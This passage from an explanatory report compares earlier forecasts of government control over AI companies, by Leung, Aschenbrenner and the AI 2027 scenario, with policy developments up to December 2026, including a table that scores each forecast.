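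Some of these differences favour governments. Dependence makes control harder, but it also gives officials a stronger motive for it. Because only a few companies can build the best models, a private request or a letter is much more effective than it would be in an industry with hundreds of producers.

### How earlier forecasts have done

Leung made her predictions in 2019, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Aschenbrenner published his essays in June 2024, and a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario, in April 2025.

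| Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Leung: laws will increasingly constrain AI companies | Partly right: state and European laws, but no federal licensing law |
| Leung: the state will press companies to serve defence | Right |
| Leung: some companies will meet resistance from staff and public, others will sell to the state readily | Right |
| Leung: researchers will lose political influence | Unclear |
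| Leung: the state will use export controls | Right for chips, briefly right for models |
| Aschenbrenner: a government-led AI project by 2027 or 2028 | Not yet due |
| *AI 2027*: the Pentagon begins to contract directly with the leading company in late 2026 | Too late: such agreements existed by July 2025 |
| *AI 2027*: clearances and government security staff at that company during 2027 | Not yet due |

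Leung's forecasts did well, but she predicted directions of change without giving dates, which made them harder to disprove. Her main error was expecting much of the government's control to come through legislation, when presidents and department heads have acted mostly through orders, letters and requests. Her prediction about researchers is hard to judge. The 1,300 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* helped to inspire a bill, but chief executives signed too, so the statement does not show that researchers can prevail against their employers.

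Aschenbrenner correctly expected that new capabilities would bring in the security agencies. The NSA's role in testing and the June memorandum's plan for high-security computing centres both fit his forecast. But he also expected the leading efforts to combine into one national project. There was little sign of that by December 2026, when the six companies in the September accord were still competitors.

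*AI 2027* describes a scenario and does not predict that every event will happen on schedule. Most of its government measures come in 2027, after Chinese spies steal a model from the leading American company. Officials then place their own security staff at the company and consider using the Defense Production Act to take computing power from its rivals. Throughout the scenario, the government works more and more closely with that one company. The real Pentagon did nearly the opposite in 2026, when it expelled one of the leading developers and signed agreements with eight other companies.
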